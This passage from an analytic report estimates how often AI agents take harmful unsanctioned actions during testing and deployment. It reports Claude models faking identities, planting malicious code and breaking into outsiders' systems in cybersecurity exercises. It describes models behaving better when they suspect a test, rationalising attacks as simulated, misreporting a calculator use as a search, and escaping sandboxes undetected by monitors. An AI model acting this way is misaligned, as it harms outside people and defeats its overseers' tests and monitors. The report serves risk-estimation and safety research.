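The context had four main parts. The model could reach the internet, it had been told it couldn't, nobody had said which systems were off limits, and in most cases it couldn't complete the exercise as intended. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. An ATHEANA-style search with prompts such as "missing", "impossible" and "misleading" might have found a similar scenario, but only if someone had questioned whether the test environment was sealed.

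After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 22% for Opus 4.7.

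These rates are probably too high for ordinary tests, because the model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The estimate can be checked against one set of runs on the real internet. In AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. UK AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so the context was different. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

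Anthropic hasn't published the other term, the number of runs in which this context arose. We can estimate it if we assume that the simulated rates also held in the real tests. Four intrusions by Opus 4.7 at 22% imply about 18 runs in the context, and one by Mythos 5 at 82% implies about 1.2. The research model has no published rate, but a rate between 22% and 82% would add 1.2 to 4.5 runs. The total is 21 to 24 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 6,500.

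This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and multiplying it by the same conditional rates only returns the six intrusions we started with. Anthropic could check it by counting the runs in which the internet was open and the exercise had no reachable solution. If there were 2,000 such runs, the real conditional rate was about 0.3%, and the simulation greatly overstated the danger.

If a company runs 100,000 similar tests and the context arises in 1 of every 6,500, it will arise about 15 times. The next table uses Anthropic's conditional rates and those from a second set of simulations. In that second set, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 100 scenarios.

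| Model | Anthropic's rate | Expected harmful runs | UK AISI's rate | Expected harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 12 | 60% | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 5 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 5 | 0.3% | 0.05 |

The two sets of simulations roughly agree on Mythos 5, but they differ by a factor of about 30 for Opus 5 and about 110 for Mythos 5.1. Chance can't explain these gaps, because the margin of error on Anthropic's figures, with 150 runs, is only about eight percentage points either way. Anthropic's broader definition of harm explains part of the difference, and differences between the scenarios presumably explain the rest. UK AISI also cautions that the newer Claude models may have done well because they more often suspected they were in an alignment test.

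The last term is recovery. Nobody stopped any of the seven intrusions before the model gained access, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later found that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. It says its new live monitors catch this behaviour reliably but gives no miss rate. If monitors stopped nine in ten harmful runs, every estimate in the table would fall tenfold.

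Exposure and behaviour are also harder to separate here than in a reactor, where a gauge fails regardless of who is on shift. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it had found during the exercise, and the early Opus 4.6 cut off its own target. A more persistent or resourceful model would probably end up in this situation more often, so a company can't assume its next model will have the same exposure.

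### Measured, judged and missing

| Term | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions found | 4 incidents in 7 runs | Measured |
| Transcripts searched | 141,006, then about 481 million | Measured |
| Share of incidents the scans catch | Unknown | Missing |
| Number of independent events | 4, but possibly 1 | Judged |
| How often the context arises | About 1 in 6,500 tests, by working backwards | Missing |
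| Conditional rate | 60% to 82% for Mythos 5, and 0.3% to 33% for the two newer models | Measured in simulation, with a judgement that it applies to real tests |
| Effect of evidence and instructions | Differs by model | Measured at a few moments in three transcripts |
| Recovery | A tenfold reduction, as an example | Judged |
| Severe incidents in other contexts | None found in about 481 million transcripts | Measured, apart from any the scans missed |

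The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per transcript for other contexts, provided the scan detects every case and the transcripts are independent. This bound is a measured counterpart to the residual in MERMOS, but it applies mostly to work in which the model had no internet access.

The estimate also describes conditions that Anthropic has since tried to change. In August it asked its testing partners to block internet access by default, check that every exercise is solvable, state what is off limits and monitor runs live. If partners comply, the context should become rarer and recovery more likely. A rate calculated from the 2026 incidents would then be too high as a forecast for this context, and it still couldn't be used to predict the rate in a new, untested one.

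METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it may be able to count how often the context arose without an intrusion. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its other work on Anthropic that autumn dealt with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on that risk report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

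## Whether rates measured in tests hold in deployment and for new models

The estimate from the Claude intrusions used conditional rates from simulated exercises and depended on those rates also holding on the real internet. Every forecast depends on a similar assumption, because it applies rates from past runs to future ones. An agent may behave differently outside the test, and its developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone uses the forecast.

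### Crews who know they are being watched

Simulator crews also know someone is observing them, and they expect something to go wrong. A crew waiting for a fault may spot it sooner than one on a quiet night shift, which would make the measured failure rate too low. The measured rate can also be too high. The French estimate of 0.2 for closing off a relief valve came from simulator counts, and the crews may have been responding out of habit.

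HRA researchers have mostly worked with this limitation, because real accidents are too rare to compare with simulated ones. The Halden and American studies and the SACADA and HuREX data programmes all rely on simulators. When the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency rated methods for "empirical validity", it asked whether their numbers correlate with other data on human reliability, so a method could do well without being compared with real accidents. Neither SPAR-H's eight factors nor CREAM's nine conditions include whether the person is being observed.

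Being watched may also matter less for the errors that concern nuclear analysts most. At Halden, all seven crews with a false indicator failed to shut the backup valve in time, although they knew researchers were watching. Being watched doesn't correct a mistaken belief, so an agent that mistakes the only copy of a file for junk will probably delete it whether or not it suspects a test. Suspecting a test matters more when the agent knows people would disapprove of the action, because it can then choose to hold back.

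### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, whether or not it says so. UK AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Other measurements are lower, partly because they count different things.

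| Model and setting | What counted as awareness | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, UK AISI's test | It considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Awareness of a test shaped one of its choices | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI's tests | It correctly identified a test | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI's tests | It disclosed its awareness | 2.3% |
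| Claude Opus 4.5, the 11 environments for unsanctioned behaviour | It voiced a belief or suspicion | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, tests for scheming | Its written reasoning mentioned being tested | 27% |
| GPT-5.2, real conversations | Its written reasoning mentioned being tested | 0.018% |

*Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports the Opus 4.6 figures. The model's predecessor recognised 72% of tests and mentioned this in 11% of interactions, so Opus 4.6 recognised more tests but mentioned it less often. Counting only what a model says therefore understates its awareness. To obtain the 43% figure, Anthropic examined the model's internal states, and a second model judged whether awareness had influenced a choice.

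The setting matters a great deal too. In Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, Opus 4.5 voiced suspicion in anywhere from 2% to 69% of runs.

The effect on a rate is easy to calculate if we know how the model behaves in each case. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, the measured rate is

*r* = *a* × *r*ₛ + (1 − *a*) × *r*ᵤ,

where *r*ₛ is its rate of harmful actions when it suspects a test and *r*ᵤ is the rate when it doesn't. Suppose *r*ₛ is 0.1% and *r*ᵤ is 5%. A test that arouses suspicion in 96% of runs gives a rate of 0.3%. If the model is suspicious in only 5% of real jobs, its rate there is 4.8%, or 16 times as high. More runs of the same test won't reduce this error.

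Discarding the suspicious runs only partly solves the problem. It would leave 40 of 1,000 runs, and zero harmful actions in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The remaining runs may also be unusual, for example because the model noticed less of what was going on.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort multipliers as well as base rates. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts raised the odds that recent Claude models suspected a test, at most doubling them. If suspicion makes a model behave better, a goal conflict encourages harmful actions but also indirectly discourages them by raising suspicion. The measured odds ratio would then be too low for real work, where the same conflict might not make the model suspicious.

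### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The clearest experimental evidence is that models act harmfully less often when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. OpenAI also says that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

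Suspicion of being tested doesn't always stop a model from taking unsanctioned actions. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, Claude Opus 4.1 managed a company's emails. It took the unsanctioned action in 78% of runs, and its output expressed this suspicion in 68% of a random sample of runs, so both must have occurred in at least about 46% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how awareness affected unsanctioned behaviour, but found no strong evidence either way in their data.

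Suspecting a test might even raise the rate of harmful actions, depending on what the model thinks the test involves. A model that thinks someone is grading its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks the people and computers around it are simulated may conclude that it can't hurt anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that the targets were simulated may therefore have served more to justify the attacks than to cause them.

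The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models attacked less because of better training or because they realised they were in a test.

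There is therefore no general correction for awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for publishing how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of tests but saying little about whether awareness makes it behave better or worse, or by how much. Without an estimate of that effect, nobody can separate *r*ₛ from *r*ᵤ.

### Tests built from real conversations

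One way round the problem is to make tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations that users had with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers repeat the check on real traffic to see how accurately the test predicted the rates of misbehaviour.

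OpenAI asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests. They also classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, so their classifications barely distinguished the simulation from real use.

In 13 comparisons where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't.

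The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the test software and the real product. They estimate that with identical software, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

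These results come from chat, where the simulation needs only one more reply. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools and gave it access to a copy of the code, the original run, past tool responses and read-only network services. The imitation can reproduce failures from the original run, such as a lost connection, which matters because Jha and colleagues found that ordinary errors were a major trigger of unsafe behaviour.

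In a trial with about 120,000 runs by employees' coding agents, a model tried to tell the real continuation of a run from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but OpenAI hasn't yet shown that forecasts for agents are as accurate as those for chat.

Even a perfect simulation can miss rare harms. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

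### When a new model arrives

Analysts can use old human error rates for decades, as they have with THERP's, because a nuclear plant replaces a few operators at a time and trains the newcomers on the same procedures. But a company can replace the model behind all its agents in a day, and rates measured on the old model may not apply to the new one.

A rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Applying the old rate to Mythos 5.2 would have overestimated how often it did this in similar scenarios by a factor of about 13.

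Awareness of being tested could account for some of this drop. Suppose Mythos 5.2 would still have done it 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did. Suspicion would then have to influence its behaviour in 92% of scenarios to produce a rate of 3.1%. UK AISI's figure of 96% is high enough, but it counts every case in which the model only considered the possibility of a test. If awareness shaped the model's choices in only 43% of scenarios, as in Anthropic's audits, the rate would fall only to 22%, and something else would have to explain the rest. These percentages come from different tests, so we can't use them to determine how much of the drop awareness explains.

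Other comparisons also show large differences between models in the same test. In UK AISI's cybersecurity challenge, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only other model of the seven to do so. That leaves one such run among the other six models' 79 runs, or 1.3%.

In the email environment mentioned above, the rate of unsanctioned actions fell from 78% for Opus 4.1 to 6% for Opus 4.5. The two models voiced suspicion in 68% and 69% of these runs, so a rise in stated suspicion can't explain the drop. But in the computer-chip scenario, where not sending an email counts as unsanctioned, the rate rose from 7% to 14%, so a developer can't get the new model's rates by multiplying all the old model's rates by one number.

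Changes are sometimes much smaller, as in the nine fairly stable categories for GPT-5.4. Rates can also drift without a new release. OpenAI found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the model's instructions may have caused some of that variation.

### Whether the effects of conditions carry over

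The evidence partly supports the idea that multipliers stay the same even when base rates don't. In the email environment, Järviniemi and colleagues measured base rates from 0% for GPT-5 to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the large effects of goal conflicts and goal instructions were nearly always in the same direction.

The size of these effects varies much more between models, and for some conditions, such as irrelevant material or the removal of tools, the direction varies too. An old model's multipliers are therefore a reasonable guide to which conditions to test first on a new model, but they don't replace the tests. A safeguard that relies on an instruction needs particular care, because a developer who assumes the safeguard still works may not notice that the new model ignores the instruction.

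### What an estimate has to specify

The software around the model needs the same treatment as the model. Qu and colleagues found very different rates for one model in different agent products, so an update to the product could change the rate as much as a new model would.

When Järviniemi and colleagues slightly reworded the user's instructions, the rate of unsanctioned behaviour hardly changed. Changing something relevant to the task, such as how serious a problem had to be before the model should report it, had a large effect. Angell and colleagues found that rewording had far larger effects, but they looked at the worst of 25 versions of a request, while Järviniemi and colleagues looked at average effects. A developer can probably ignore small differences in wording when estimating an average rate, but not when estimating the risk from the worst wording of a request.

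An adequate estimate might read: "Version 3.2 of the model, in the June release of our coding product, with file deletion on and approval requests off, permanently deletes a file without permission in 2 to 9 of every 100,000 jobs for small software companies. Reviewers confirmed the cases, and the monitor catches about 80% of the deletions we plant as tests." If the company turns approval requests on or sells the product to hospitals, it needs a new estimate.

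### Whether measurement can keep up

A sceptic could argue that these problems make rate estimates useless. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million runs without a harmful action, and the model may be obsolete before anyone finishes checking them. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models' propensities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release, which would make tests least reliable for the most dangerous models.

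The reply is that an estimate doesn't have to be permanent. A developer can repeat the measurements for every release and correct the forecast as real counts come in. If the forecast is worth as much as *k*₀ events in *n*₀ runs, and the company then confirms *k* events in *n* real runs, the new estimate is

(*k*₀ + *k*)/(*n*₀ + *n*).

Suppose a company estimates from tests that 10 events occur per million runs, and gives that estimate as much weight as one event observed in 100,000 runs. It then confirms 8 events in the first 200,000 real runs. Adding these together gives 9 events in 300,000 runs, so the new estimate is 30 per million.

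When the next model arrives, the company can keep the old estimate but give it a tenth of the weight, as if it came from 0.9 events in 30,000 runs. If the new model then completes 100,000 runs without an event, the estimate falls to about 7 per million. With the old record at full weight, it would be 23 per million. The right discount depends on how much rates have changed between earlier releases, and after a thirteenfold change the old record should get very little weight.

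Developers can improve the forecast before release by using anchor scenarios, which are fixed tests run on every model, including older ones whose rates in real use are known. Gertman and colleagues wanted comparable tasks with known error rates for INTENT but couldn't find any. An AI developer can build up such a collection from its own products.

The choice of anchors matters, however. OpenAI tried something similar with prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, and fitted a line relating the test results to real rates. Those prompts predicted the direction of large changes correctly in only 7 of 13 comparisons, which is about chance. Anchors taken from ordinary work would probably do better. Developers should also keep some anchors secret, because models may learn to recognise published tests. Järviniemi and colleagues used a label common in published alignment tests and saw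 a small change in the most capable models' behaviour.

This reply is convincing for mistakes that happen often enough to count. A company can release a new model to a small share of its users first, and correct a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 20 before most users have the model. The reply is much weaker for rare disasters, because the first event that could correct the forecast would be a disaster. Early counts also wouldn't reveal a hostile model that was waiting for a better opportunity. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, partly so that they can alter internal states during alignment tests. If evaluators could reliably suppress a model's awareness of being tested, they could measure *r*ᵤ directly.

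Developers also have to remeasure their monitors for each new model. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UK AISI experiment in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. If a monitor's detection rate falls from 85% to 55%, the same number of confirmed events implies about 1.5 times as many real ones. A company that kept using the old detection rate could mistake a drop in detection for an improvement in safety.
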